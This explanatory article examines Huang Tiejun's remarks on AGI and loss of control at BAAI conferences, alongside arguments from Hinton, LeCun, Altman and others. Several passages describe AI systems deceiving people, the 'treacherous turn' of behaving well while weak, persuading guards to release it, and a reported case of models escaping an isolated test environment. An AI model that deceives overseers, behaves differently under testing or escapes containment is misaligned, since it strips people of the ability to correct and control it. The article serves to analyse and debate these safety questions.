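# Huang Tiejun on AGI and safety at the BAAI Conference, 2023–2024

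## Who is Huang Tiejun, and what was said about AI safety at the BAAI Conferences?

Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) is a professor in Peking University's School of Computer Science and chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 智源研究院), a non-profit research laboratory that opened in 2018. As its founding president, he ran it while it built some of China's first large language models. He spoke at BAAI's annual conference in Beijing in June 2023 and June 2024 about artificial general intelligence (machines that match or exceed people at everything) and the dangers he saw in it.

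Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three Chinese researchers, traces his interest in the subject to a 2015 article on a machine "superbrain". It counts a 2021 paper that Huang wrote with six colleagues among the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of the risks. His approach to the technology draws heavily on biology. In a lecture at the 2026 conference, summarised in Huanqiu's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026), he described a vision chip and camera modelled on the primate retina, and BAAI's simulations of a nematode worm and a human heart.

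Huang spoke at the 2023 conference as BAAI's president (院长), a title that English reports also translate as dean or director, and at the 2024 conference as its chairman (理事长), when Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远) was president. The previous chairman was Zhang Hongjiang, who was also the first. Knight (2023), in *Chinese and US Scientists Are Equally Unsettled by AI*, a WIRED newsletter of 15 June 2023, still calls Zhang the chair. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), a March announcement from the research organisation FAR.AI, names Zhang as founding chairman and Huang as current chairman. Later that month, the China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024), the record of a seminar on AI governance, also calls Zhang "founding chairman". Huang therefore became chairman between mid-June 2023 and early March 2024.

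BAAI's founding members include AI companies, universities and research institutes, and JW Insights' *OpenAI CEO* reports that the Ministry of Science and Technology and Beijing's municipal government support it. In a 2025 interview, reported in *Huang Tiejun* (2025) by Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab, Huang described BAAI's task as doing what universities can't do and companies don't want to. In 2021 it released WuDao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) reports that the annual conference is nicknamed the "AI Spring Festival Gala" because of its line-up. Turing Award winners and the heads of foreign laboratories share the programme with Chinese officials, and a laboratory head who talks there about losing control of AI does so at a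 state-backed institution's public event. A vice-minister of science and technology and a deputy mayor of Beijing spoke at the 2023 opening, and the mayor spoke at the 2025 opening, as Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025) records.

The talks all use a few terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI, 人工通用智能) means, in BAAI's strict usage, a system that equals or exceeds humans in every respect. The Chinese press and public more often say 通用人工智能, a looser term for AI that can handle many kinds of task. Huanqiu's October 2023 article *通用人工智能发展和治理需同步* distinguishes the two. A large model is a neural network that can perform many tasks after being trained on very large amounts of data. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing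 control over its future.

### The 2023 conference

*New report on the state of AI safety in China*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that China's top two AI meetings, BAAI's conference and the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, had no dedicated discussion of the risks of the most advanced AI until 2023. The post adds that a few leading Chinese experts had voiced such worries since 2016, but they were exceptions.

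The 2023 session followed several public warnings about AI that spring. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. In May the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement that compared the danger of AI with that of nuclear war and pandemics. On 26 May Robin Li, chief executive of the Chinese search company Baidu, warned at a Beijing forum against losing control of advanced AI. *AI Safety in China #1*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, described this as the first known public reference to the problem by the chief executive of a major Chinese technology company. Views within BAAI differed on how urgent the risks were. Zhang told Knight that several Chinese scientists, including BAAI's director, had signed the pause letter,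 but that the laboratory had long concentrated on more immediate risks, and that "smarter models can actually make things safer."

The conference ran on 9 and 10 June, according to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) and the advance notice in Longport's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023). Only China Policy says it lasted until the 11th. More than 200 researchers and practitioners took part, some online.

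Huang appeared at least twice. After the opening ceremony, as the laboratory's president, he presented its WuDao 3.0, a family of open-source language, vision and multimodal models (the last handle several kinds of data, such as text and images), and FlagEval, its platform for testing models. On 10 June, at the forum on AI Safety and Alignment, he gave a talk about the difficulty of controlling something more intelligent than its makers.

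The forum ran all day that Saturday, starting at 9 a.m. Concordia AI co-hosted and moderated it. The speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Berkeley, Tsinghua, Peking University and BAAI.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened it by video. He predicted that AI systems would surpass human expertise in almost every domain within a decade, as Science and Technology Daily's *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023) reports, and he argued that countries would have to manage the risk together. He wanted an inclusive international process to write norms that would apply equally everywhere, and he wanted countries to verifiably build trust in one another's AI development. He said that solving alignment would take the best minds from around the world, and he hoped Chinese researchers would make major contributions.

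Altman thought scientists could start by sharing technical advances in safety while respecting intellectual property. He also suggested research on scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. Synced reports that he acknowledged how hard the international part would be, but the press summaries don't include any explanation from him of who would inspect whose laboratories. Wang Peng, a research fellow at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, said in Science and Technology Daily that international rules will be hard to agree on while some people in the United States talk up a Chinese threat with AI as a key battleground, though cooperation in certain areas might still be possible.

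Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Andrew Yao (姚期智), a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, held a dialogue. According to Wallstreetcn (2023), Russell argued that ChatGPT and GPT-4 do not really answer questions, because they do not understand the world, and that the most important worry for the moment was the apparently unconstrained competition among technology companies. Yao argued that people need to solve their own problems before they think about how to control AI, and that they need to reach a consensus soon, before anyone creates AGI and an arms race begins.

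Russell's positions are compatible, since he could have a low opinion of GPT-4's understanding and still fear what companies would build next if nobody slowed them down. But they are in some tension with the morning's keynote, in which Altman asked for cooperation while running one of the competing companies.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had left Google the month before to warn people about AI, closed the forum with a talk called "Two Paths to Intelligence". The first path is ordinary digital computing, in which knowledge is stored in a program or a set of network weights and outlasts any particular machine. The second, which he called mortal computation, needs far less energy. The network learns to use the analogue properties of the hardware it runs on, even though nobody knows exactly what those properties are. Hinton concluded that artificial networks may soon overtake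 biological ones, much sooner than he used to think. He said such systems would become very good at deceiving people and could then get them to carry out whatever actions the systems needed.

Hinton added that he knew of no case in which less intelligent things control more intelligent ones when the gap is big. This is weak evidence by itself, because no machines much more intelligent than people have existed yet. The animal precedents might also mislead because, as Hinton pointed out, AI systems did not evolve and so may lack the competitive, aggressive goals of hominids. He called that a fairly small advantage. He had no solution and told the young researchers in the audience that he hoped they would find one.

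Other speakers at the conference discussed the engineering side of the problem. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who directs the Future of Life Institute, argued for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do. He thought it much easier than neuroscience because a researcher can examine and alter every neuron and weight in an artificial network, while a brain scientist can record only a limited number of neurons at once and must respect ethical limits. Joseph Sifakis, another Turing Award winner, asked how anyone could validate the properties and intentions of systems that are not easy to explain. He considered a system explainable if a mathematical model, or another model people can understand, describes its behaviour. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the alarm was somewhat overblown.

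### The 2024 conference

In the year between the two conferences, Chinese officials began to speak at international meetings about human control of AI. At the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, in summer 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said people must keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2024 Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that human control over AI was a red line, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a review of that year.

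Domestic rules developed more slowly. China's interim measures on generative AI, which regulators issued in July 2023, do not address loss of control over AI. A model AI law that a group of scholars published in August 2023, which had no official status, would require anyone seeking a permit for the riskiest kinds of AI to show that they could prevent loss of control. In March 2024, BAAI also collaborated on the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western scientists called for red lines in AI development.

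The sixth BAAI Conference took place on 14 and 15 June 2024. Synced's *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024) reports that Huang presided over the opening ceremony as chairman and Wang, as president, delivered the annual report. Yao was a guest again, and the others included researchers from OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind, Stanford and Berkeley, and the chief executives or technology chiefs of Chinese firms such as Baidu, Zhipu AI and Baichuan AI.

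Wang's report shows how far the technology under discussion had shifted. Language models supply the understanding and reasoning that general AI needs, he said, but attaching images and sound to a language model was not the final route to a machine that understands the physical world. He wanted a single model to take in and produce every kind of data from the start, and he expected such models to move from the digital world into robots. BAAI showed work in that direction:

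- Emu 3, one model for text, images and video, which the laboratory planned to release gradually, after safety evaluations;
- robots that grasped objects in real-world experiments with a success rate above 95%;
- NaVid, a system that steers a robot from its camera feed and spoken-style instructions, without a map;
- Cradle, a framework that lets an AI agent operate a computer with mouse and keyboard as a person does.

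In 2023 the laboratory's main exhibits produced or analysed text and pictures. A year later, several of them took actions on a computer or in a room. This matters for safety because a system that acts can do damage by mistake before anyone has read its output. The commercial and political setting had also become tougher, contrary to what Altman had asked for. *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools* (Jiang, 2024) presents BAAI's releases that week as part of China's effort to advance despite American attempts to curb its access to technology.

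It is much harder to establish how the 2024 conference treated safety. No programme or speaker list for a safety session has been found, so any arguments made at one can't be compared with those of Altman, Russell, Yao and Hinton. It would be rash to conclude that BAAI had dropped the topic, given the meeting it had helped to host three months earlier.

According to Huanqiu, Huang's 2026 lecture revisited a timetable for the development of AGI that he had put forward at the 2024 conference, with a risk attached to each level. Huanqiu does not name the session in which he first presented it.

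### What survives of Huang's remarks

Very little of what Huang said at either conference is available in his own words. The main evidence for his safety talk of 10 June 2023 is one sentence in Concordia AI's newsletter. Concordia AI co-hosted the forum, so it is a good source for his subject and conclusion, but the sentence is a paraphrase. It was also published at least two months after the talk, since the same issue covers events of mid-August. No video or transcript of the talk has turned up, although the forum was due to be livestreamed, according to Longport's notice. For LeCun's lecture, PingWest published a rough live transcript.

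The press summaries also need care. Synced reports that Altman called for "API governance", but he must have said AGI, and that Hinton warned of bad actors manipulating "electrodes", which must mean electorates. Science and Technology Daily quotes Huang on whether people can manage AI in an article that opens with the conference, but does not state where or when he said it.

The evidence for 2024 is weaker, because the account of his timetable dates from two years after the event. Huang may have revised the wording or the dates in the meantime, and one level is now described as "happening at present", which was presumably written for 2026. His conclusions can be linked to the conferences with fair confidence, but most of the reasoning behind them has to come from articles and interviews from other dates and for other audiences.

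## Why did Huang say that AGI was approaching?

At the 2024 conference, Huang gave a timetable for AGI, so by then he thought it was close enough to predict when it would arrive. No known account of his 2023 safety talk includes such a prediction. It is also unclear whether he described separate technical routes to AGI at either conference.

Over the years Huang has discussed three routes to AGI: training large models on data, building robots that learn by acting in the world (embodied AI), and reproducing the brain. In 2015 he expected brain-like hardware to produce AGI around 2045. In 2026 he told one interviewer that large models meant AGI already existed "to a certain extent", and told reporters at that year's conference that robots might match people at everyday physical work in two or three years.

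The routes had begun to merge by 2024. That year BAAI showed Emu3, a model for text, images and video that later became a robot controller. In a 2026 interview with the Chinese outlet The Intellectual, translated in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, Huang said that the controller did as well as purpose-built robotics models on CALVIN, a test of long sequences of robot actions.

### Two meanings of "general"

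Whether AGI is near depends a good deal on what "general" means. In an October 2023 article in Huanqiu, BAAI used the English term "general artificial intelligence" (GAI) for the looser sense (AI that can handle many kinds of task) and kept "AGI" for the strict one. The two Chinese terms use the same characters in a different order. BAAI thought GAI should be encouraged and AGI called for strict precautions. BAAI signed the article as an institution, so it is not evidence of what Huang said in June.

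"AGI is approaching" is easy to defend if it refers to GAI. Large models could already write, translate and program in 2023, and every new skill made them more general. In the strict sense, it means that machines will soon be at least as good as people at everything, and one missing ability, such as clearing a dinner table, is enough to make that false.

BAAI wrote that it was hard to predict when GAI would become AGI in the strict sense. It expected large models to bring ten to twenty years of economic benefits, but this forecast was about GAI and did not give a date for AGI.

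English usage adds to the confusion. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses "GAI" for computers that match or exceed human skill at most or all tasks, which is close to what BAAI calls AGI.

### Huang's reasons

Huang's case starts with the unexpected abilities in language and logical reasoning that models showed as developers made them bigger. BAAI's 2023 article called this "emergence". Huang dates the turning point to 2018 and the first GPT. Before then, he told The Intellectual, people designed every piece of an AI system's logic. Afterwards they trained a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and let the abilities develop.

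During training, the model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's parameters to make a better prediction more likely next time. As an example of what a model can learn this way, Huang cites the classic novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, where clues in one chapter foreshadow events dozens of chapters later. The Transformer, the network design behind most large models, can relate any two tokens in the text it is given, so it can pick up such links. Huang thinks the purpose of intelligence is this kind of prediction. An animal deciding whether to flee also uses the past to infer the future.

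Emergence was a good reason to expect GAI to keep improving, but it is a weaker reason to expect AGI. Nobody foresaw which abilities would appear, so nobody can be confident that the missing ones will.

Some researchers also think that scaling is reaching its limits. Huang replies that only the supply of language data is running out, and that developers can still train on images, robot actions and scientific measurements. He says that Emu3.5, the 2025 version of BAAI's model, began to predict physical cause and effect as it grew. But he also describes the idea that the method can be extended to every kind of data as "still just our belief", which seems accurate.

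His argument about speed and memory is older. Logogram lists the advantages that Huang attributed to machines in his 2015 "superbrain" essay. They could accumulate data, run on better components than the brain's, work without stopping, cooperate in any number and improve themselves repeatedly. In later remarks he said that AI operates thousands of times faster than people. In 2023 he pointed out that AI already had access to sensors more precise than human sense organs, and that language models had more general knowledge than any individual.

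Once a machine can do what a person does, these advantages would quickly make it much more productive than the person. But they give little indication of when a machine will get that far. Calculators have been faster than people at arithmetic for decades without coming any closer to general intelligence.

Huang's most distinctive argument is that engineers can build intelligence before scientists understand it. In 2015 he saw no fundamental barrier to approximating the human brain, physically or in simulation. Copying the brain would require a detailed map of its structure, but perhaps not a theory of how that structure produces thought.

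By 2026 he was applying the same reasoning to large models. Evolution produced intelligence through a process that biologists still only partly understand, and he thinks training can do something similar, with the Transformer acting as the DNA and the data as the environment. He compared AI developers to the Wright brothers, who flew before anyone had a mature theory of aerodynamics. He said that if researchers insisted on understanding everything first, they might not build AI even in 300 years. According to Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab, he had told the Beijing News in May 2025 that science depends on the inspiration of genius, while technology depends more on material resources and repeated trial and error.

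Huang sees all this as one line of thought. The title of his closing lecture at the 2026 conference's neuroscience forum was a phrase from Confucius about a single thread running through everything. Huanqiu reports that he quoted Alan Turing's remark that people can see only a short distance ahead but can see plenty that needs doing. The 2015 essay ends with the same quotation.

The history of technology gives Huang some support, as do large models, which worked before anyone could explain them. But his argument shows only that a lack of understanding need not stop people from building AGI. It doesn't show how much work remains, and the same lack of understanding makes forecasting harder.

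The Wright brothers also had a clear test of success, which was whether their plane flew. Huang thinks intelligence is infinitely complex and that any finite set of measurements shows only a small part of it. If so, it is hard to see how anyone could establish that a machine had matched people in every respect.

The comparison with evolution is also imperfect, because organisms evolved by interacting with their surroundings, while most large models learned from a fixed collection of data. Huang partly acknowledged this at the 2026 conference, when he told reporters that static data was no longer enough and that robots would need a great deal of live, interactive data (Zhidongxi, *70分钟深度对话黄铁军*, 2026).

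### The forecasts

Huang's dated predictions are about different things, and only some of them are about AGI.

| When he made it | What he predicted | By when |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | People would know whether machines can surpass humans | 2025 |
| 2015 | AGI based on analogue hardware | About 2045 |
| 2024 | AI would perceive the world as humans do, be able to do anything they can, and be orders of magnitude faster | About 2044 |
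| June 2026 | Robots would match people at everyday physical work | 2028 or 2029 |

Logogram does not name the occasion of the 2024 forecast, so it may or may not come from the conference.

Huang's prediction for 2025 is hard to judge. He said that people would know by then whether machines could surpass humans, not that machines would already have done so. By 2025 machines had surpassed humans at many tasks, but researchers still disagreed about whether the methods of the day could enable them to do so at the rest.

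Oddly, Huang's date for AGI barely moved in nine years. In 2015 he was thinking about analogue hardware modelled on the brain. By 2024 large models trained on ordinary digital chips had become the leading approach and improved faster than most researchers expected. A forecast based on the details of one route should have changed when another route overtook it. This suggests that he based the 2045 date mostly on a general expectation of exponential progress. In Huang's defence, his 2024 forecast includes perceiving the world as humans do, and success with text is weaker evidence of progress there.

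Other prominent figures in AI also thought AGI was approaching. Zhang Yaqin (2024), head of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, expected it within 15 to 20 years in *人工智能发展的一些观点*, an essay dated eight days before the 2024 conference opened. He also thought that new designs might overturn the current ones within five years. Altman's forecast at the 2023 conference was much shorter, at ten years.

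### The case against large models

LeCun argued the opposite on 9 June 2023, the day before Huang's safety talk. According to PingWest's transcript, he said current AI was "nowhere near reaching human level intelligence" and that large language models make stupid mistakes because they do not really reason or plan.

One of his reasons was that a network performs a fixed number of computing steps between input and output, however hard the problem. Another was mathematical. Suppose each new token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that these errors are independent. Then the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is

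P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance. LeCun concluded that developers could not fix models that generate text one token at a time. He predicted that within five years "nobody in their right mind" would use them.

He proposed a system built around a world model, an internal model that predicts the results of the system's possible actions. The system would imagine several sequences of actions and choose the one with the lowest cost. He admitted that nobody had built the complete system, and when he asked himself whether it would lead to human-level intelligence, he answered "perhaps".

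Later evidence counts against the part of his argument about reasoning. By late 2026, language models had solved famous open problems in mathematics and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This work takes many thousands of tokens, and it would almost never succeed if errors built up as the formula implies.

The formula assumes that errors are never corrected, but a model can notice a mistake and go back, or a program can test its work and reject what fails. The limit on computing steps applies to each token, so a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering gets many more steps. LeCun could fairly reply that developers have added a lot to the systems he criticised, including tools and further training. But these systems still mostly generate text one token at a time, the feature he thought would doom them. His five-year prediction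 runs until June 2028, and so far there is no sign of people abandoning such models.

LeCun's argument about the physical world was stronger. He pointed out that a ten-year-old can learn to clear a table and fill a dishwasher in minutes, and that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Huang's own comments in 2026 largely support this. He told Huanqiu that world models were still at an early stage if the aim is a robot that can cope with any situation. In the same article, the AI researcher An Bo (安波) described AI that can "dream" but not yet stably. When such models predict too far ahead, their errors accumulate, much as LeCun had described for text, so the picture blurs and objects vanish.

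The two men disagreed most directly about video. LeCun thought next-token prediction was fine for text, where a model can assign a probability to each possible word. A video frame has far too many possible versions for that, so a network trained to predict one tends to produce a blurry average. He wanted systems to predict a compact summary of the next frame and ignore most of the detail.

With Emu3, BAAI got round the problem by converting images, video and robot actions into discrete tokens, which the model could treat like words. In the results, which *Nature* published in early 2026, Emu3 matched leading specialised models at perceiving and generating images and video. This is good evidence against LeCun's claim that this kind of prediction could work only for text. It doesn't resolve his complaint about wasted detail, and Huang has since made a similar one. He told reporters at the 2026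 conference that a robot should not have to process thirty images a second, each with a million pixels, when the human eye can respond to a single flash of light and ignore the rest.

Chinese scientists also had doubts. Zhang Bo (张钹), a founder of AI research in China, spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference a month after the 2023 BAAI meeting. He had repeatedly asked ChatGPT for the words of Tsinghua University's song, and it kept making them up even after he had typed in the right ones, according to Wen Hui Bao's *浪潮翻涌，握住未来发展“金钥匙”* (2023). Zhang still called the system a step towards AGI, because it could converse much like a person and handle many tasks in any field, whereas earlier AI could handle only a single task in a limited field. But he thought researchers would find the "golden key" to further progress only by learning how large models work internally.

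Huang disagrees. When The Intellectual suggested to him that a model nobody can explain isn't truly general intelligence, he called that "a typical bookish mindset". Progress since then supports Huang's view on capability, since models have improved enormously while researchers still understand only parts of how they work. The evidence on reliability better supports Zhang's worry. Models still state falsehoods with confidence, and it is hard to know in advance when they will without a fuller explanation of how they reach their answers.

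Zhang's answer was a "third generation" of AI that would combine the explicit knowledge of older expert systems with learning from data. Hannas and colleagues find that China is pursuing several alternatives to large language models, including brain-inspired ones. The brain-inspired approach Huang favoured in 2015 therefore still has supporters, though he now calls next-token prediction the only path that can handle every kind of data.

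### Does AGI already exist?

In the interview with The Intellectual, Huang said that AGI had "already been realized to a certain extent". His evidence was that large models could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, and that they were more capable than many people. He defined AGI broadly, as a system that can perform a wide variety of tasks as humans do. BAAI had called such a system GAI in 2023.

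He contrasted it with a stricter idea of AGI, which he traced to the 1990s and which required self-awareness. In that sense, he said, nobody had achieved AGI yet, "or at least it remains an open question." At the 2026 conference, Zhidongxi reports, he added that AI did not have the human kind of consciousness but had begun to behave in some ways as if it were conscious. He seems to count the ability to choose one's own problems as part of self-awareness. He told the same reporters that nobody can credit research entirely to AI until it is self-aware, because somebody has to decide that the problem is worth solving.

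This test differs from BAAI's 2023 test, which was based on performance and did not include self-awareness. A machine could meet either test without meeting the other. Even on Huang's account, AGI had not arrived by June 2026 under BAAI's 2023 standard, because he thought robots were still two or three years from doing an ordinary person's physical work.

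## Why did Huang think AGI might escape human control?

In his talk at the 2023 safety forum, Huang argued that people would struggle to control something more intelligent than themselves. Science and Technology Daily quoted him on 29 June 2023 as calling the management of AI "a big challenge", but not an impossible one. He pointed out that people are also "unpredictable intelligent systems" and have long had ethics, laws and regulations to govern their behaviour.

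The comparison works best for machines about as capable as people. Laws restrain unpredictable humans partly because no individual is stronger than everyone else combined, and because police and courts can usually work out what an offender did. Neither would be true of an AGI far more capable than its overseers, so Huang's reassurance fits the AI of 2023 better than the machines he had warned about at the forum.

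At the 2024 conference, Huang gave a timetable that pairs each stage of AI's development with a danger. Huanqiu's 2026 account calls it a five-level timetable, though it runs from Level 0 to Level 5.

| Level | What AI has achieved | When | Danger or consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thinking below the human level | Already past | People misuse it, by accident or on purpose |
| 1 | Thinking above the human level | Under way in 2026 | People choose between "lying flat" (giving up effort) and "rational trust" |
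| 2 | Superhuman ability in a physical body | About 2035 | People can no longer control it physically |
| 3 | Consciousness, from combining perception and thought | No date reported | The "rise of the machines" |
| 4 | Self-awareness | No date reported | Humans may become an inferior species |
| 5 | Independence from human knowledge and the brain's design | No date reported | AGI may explore the universe alone |

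On this timetable, people lose physical control of machines before the machines become conscious. Huang's worry in 2024 therefore did not depend on machines resenting people or wanting freedom.

But the timetable and the levels, which rank what machines can do, do not explain how control would fail. That takes a separate argument, because a machine can be far stronger than its operator and still do what the operator wants, as a crane does. Strength and speed become a problem only if a machine pursues something its operators do not want and can stop them from intervening.

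### Sudden and slow dangers

According to Logogram, Huang also distinguished sudden dangers, which alarm everyone at once as the first atomic bomb did, from gradual ones that are hard to measure, such as pollution from chemical fertiliser. He counted the low-quality text that language models produce among the gradual dangers. Logogram gives no date or occasion for these remarks, so they may not come from either conference.

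Some of AI's effects are like those of fertiliser. Each farmer gains from using it and no single sack does visible harm, so farms depend on it by the time anyone has measured the damage. Fan Yaolin (2026), in *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能*, a Guangming Daily commentary by a researcher at a cyberspace safety centre under China's industry ministry, describes how something similar could happen to information. If AI-generated material keeps entering training data without screening, rare examples drop out and later models can deteriorate, an effect known as model collapse. Fan is more worried about people, because a system that adjusts its persuasion to each listener in real time could leave a society less able to judge what is true.

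Humans could lose control suddenly, if a machine disabled its own off switch, or slowly, through the "lying flat" of Level 1. In the slow case, people would leave more and more decisions to machines that decide better, and might eventually lose the skill or authority to take those decisions back. Huang's two examples suggest that the slow loss would get less attention.

### The argument from Ashby's law

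BAAI gave a theoretical reason for expecting loss of control in its October 2023 article in Huanqiu, which welcomed China's new Global AI Governance Initiative. The reasoning takes only a few lines:

1. By Ashby's law, an effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls.
2. An AGI, in the strict sense, could be more powerful than people.
3. People therefore could not, in theory, control it, and in the extreme case humanity would become extinct.

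BAAI concluded that precautions against AGI had to begin at once. It also wanted research on how the looser kind of general AI might become the strict kind.

This institutional article's conclusion resembles that of Huang's June talk, but no known text or recording shows him using Ashby's law. His comment in June that people can manage AI also fits badly with the claim that controlling AGI is theoretically impossible, unless he meant only the systems that existed then.

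W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, set out the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He called it the law of requisite variety, and by variety he meant the number of different states that something can be in. In the basic case, a disturbance occurs, a controller chooses a response, and the two together determine the outcome. Suppose that no response gives two different disturbances the same outcome. If there are *D* possible disturbances and *R* possible responses, the number of different outcomes, *O*, cannot be smaller than

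*O* ≥ *D* / *R*

Wind might push a boat off course by any whole number of metres from 0 to 11, which makes 12 possible disturbances. The pilot can move it back by 0, 1 or 2 metres, which makes 3 possible responses. The pilot can bring the boat back to 0 if it has drifted 0, 1 or 2 metres, to 3 if it has drifted 3, 4 or 5, and so on. There are then 4 possible outcomes, with the boat at 0, 3, 6 or 9 metres.

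With 3 responses to 12 disturbances, the pilot must use at least one response for four or more disturbances. Each disturbance pushes the boat a different distance, so the same correction leaves it in a different place each time, and no plan can reduce the number of possible final positions below four. To get back on course every time, the pilot would need a different correction for each of the 12 disturbances.

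BAAI's version is much broader. It compares the complexity of the whole controller with that of the whole system, whereas Ashby compared the controller's responses with the disturbances that affect its goal. The sea under the boat contains countless eddies, but the pilot can ignore any that don't move the boat. An AGI might likewise have enormously complex thoughts, most of them irrelevant to whether it harms anyone.

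BAAI also infers that a "more powerful" system would be "more complex" without explaining why. A system could outperform people at every task and still have only a few ways to affect the world, if its operators let it do nothing except answer yes or no.

The assumption that no response gives two disturbances the same outcome matters even more, because barriers break it. A dam gives the same result (the water stays behind it) for an immense number of different currents. If one response can bring up to *k* disturbances to the same outcome, the minimum becomes

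*O* ≥ *D* / (*R* × *k*)

With 12 disturbances, 3 responses and *k* = 4, a single outcome is possible. With *k* = 12, one response could be enough to achieve this. A working off switch is this kind of barrier, since it stops a computer whatever it was calculating. So Ashby's law does not rule out people controlling a machine more intelligent than they are.

In the same article, BAAI supported using AI to guard against the risks of AI. A human controller with an AI monitor has more possible responses than one without, but somebody must then make sure the monitor is reliable.

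LeCun suggested reducing the disturbances at their source. Synced reports that in his lecture at the 2023 conference, he said future systems would be controllable because people would design the cost functions that set their goals, and could ensure that the systems had no desire to dominate the world. This would work if the designers could specify exactly what they wanted and training reliably produced it. Alignment researchers are largely trying to find out whether both are possible.

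BAAI could reply that a barrier holds only against the disturbances its builders thought of. Even one that resists every technical attack fails if the system persuades the people guarding it to let it out. At the 2023 forum, Hinton gave the example of someone who wants to invade a building in Washington. He said a system skilled at deception would not have to go there, because it could convince people that they were saving democracy by invading it. In Ashby's terms, a more capable system adds disturbances that the controller did not anticipate.

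Fan argues that the contest also favors the attacker, who needs to find only one path that the defenders failed to cover. That is true of a single layer of defense, but less true of several independent layers, because the attacker has to get through each one without setting off an alarm.

By 2026, a barrier had failed in practice. *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* (Zhao, Liu and Kong, 2026) reports that OpenAI had acknowledged that models under internal evaluation got out of an isolated test environment and into another company's systems. The models were not AGI in BAAI's strict sense, but they still found a way out that their testers had not closed. The incident supports the argument about unforeseen disturbances better than Ashby's law does, though one failed barrier does not show that a better one is impossible.

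At a Beijing forum that month, several researchers concluded that absolute safety is hard to achieve and that the realistic aim is to keep lowering the risk. One of them, Zeng Yi (曾毅) of Renmin University, said his team had catalogued 176 kinds of bad human behaviour and found fewer than 30 in current large models. He inferred that many risks had not surfaced yet. Some may never surface, but it would be unsafe to design controls only for the behaviours already seen.

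### The 2021 paper

Huang had already helped write a longer account of how control might fail. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang, Duan et al., 2021), a paper in a Chinese engineering journal on which he was sixth of seven authors, traced the danger to three sources.

One of Huang's reasons was that nobody can explain how the models work. For example, if doctors cannot see which factors a diagnostic system used, they can judge its reliability only from statistics and cannot tell whether something irrelevant affected a particular diagnosis.

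Another reason was unreliable algorithms and hardware. The examples were a European rocket that failed because a number was too long for its hardware to handle, and the Wall Street "flash crash", which the researchers blamed on an incorrect assumption in an automated system. Neither involved anything close to AGI, but both show that people can lose control of a machine with practically no intelligence.

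The last source was the "uncontrollability of consciousness". People might control the first version of an AGI well, but it could then design the rules for its own further development more efficiently than they could. After repeated rounds of self-improvement, it would be far beyond human understanding. The paper ties this to the machine becoming conscious, although the reasoning applies equally to an unconscious machine that can rewrite its own software. Huang's 2024 timetable is clearer on this point, because in it physical control fails one level before consciousness appears.

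The paper's best argument is about testing. Liu and colleagues compared people and AGI to a principal and an agent, as when an owner hires a manager and cannot watch everything the manager does. An AGI could work out when to behave differently, so good behaviour in early tests would be weak evidence of its later reliability. They also cited the "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a system that cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough. Unlike the argument from Ashby's law, this explains how overseers with plenty of possible responses could still be misled, and so see no reason to use them until it was too late.

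The countermeasures cover two periods. While AGI is still in research, the paper recommends:

- working out the theory behind the models and making them interpretable;
- limiting the system's values and actions with explicit rules, and interrupting it when monitoring shows that it has broken them;
- standardising model designs, training methods, datasets and security guarantees.

The researchers thought that once AGI is in use, developers should guard against human misuse and design errors, choose the system's motives in advance and give it human values. They also wanted more international cooperation and more training of specialists. They thought Chinese universities and companies were paying too little attention to AGI's security compared with its development.

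Some of these measures run into problems that the paper itself raises. It proposes adding rules by hand so that each individual action conforms to the right values. Elsewhere it raises the problem of how a rule against harming humans could define "harm" or "human", or weigh one harm against another. A series of permitted actions can also add up to a harmful result. Fan similarly argues that checking each output of today's AI agents is no longer enough, because they can take many steps in a row, and that overseers need to be able to trace the whole sequence.

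Logogram finds the paper rambling and often unclear. The paper recommends basing AGI on meta-learning (learning how to learn), partly because this would make models easier to interpret, but a general mechanism for learning might well be harder to interpret than a specialised skill. It treats "consciousness" as something to develop in one place and as a danger in another. It describes evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, soon afterwards describes this as extremely difficult, and then falls back on simulating an entire human brain.

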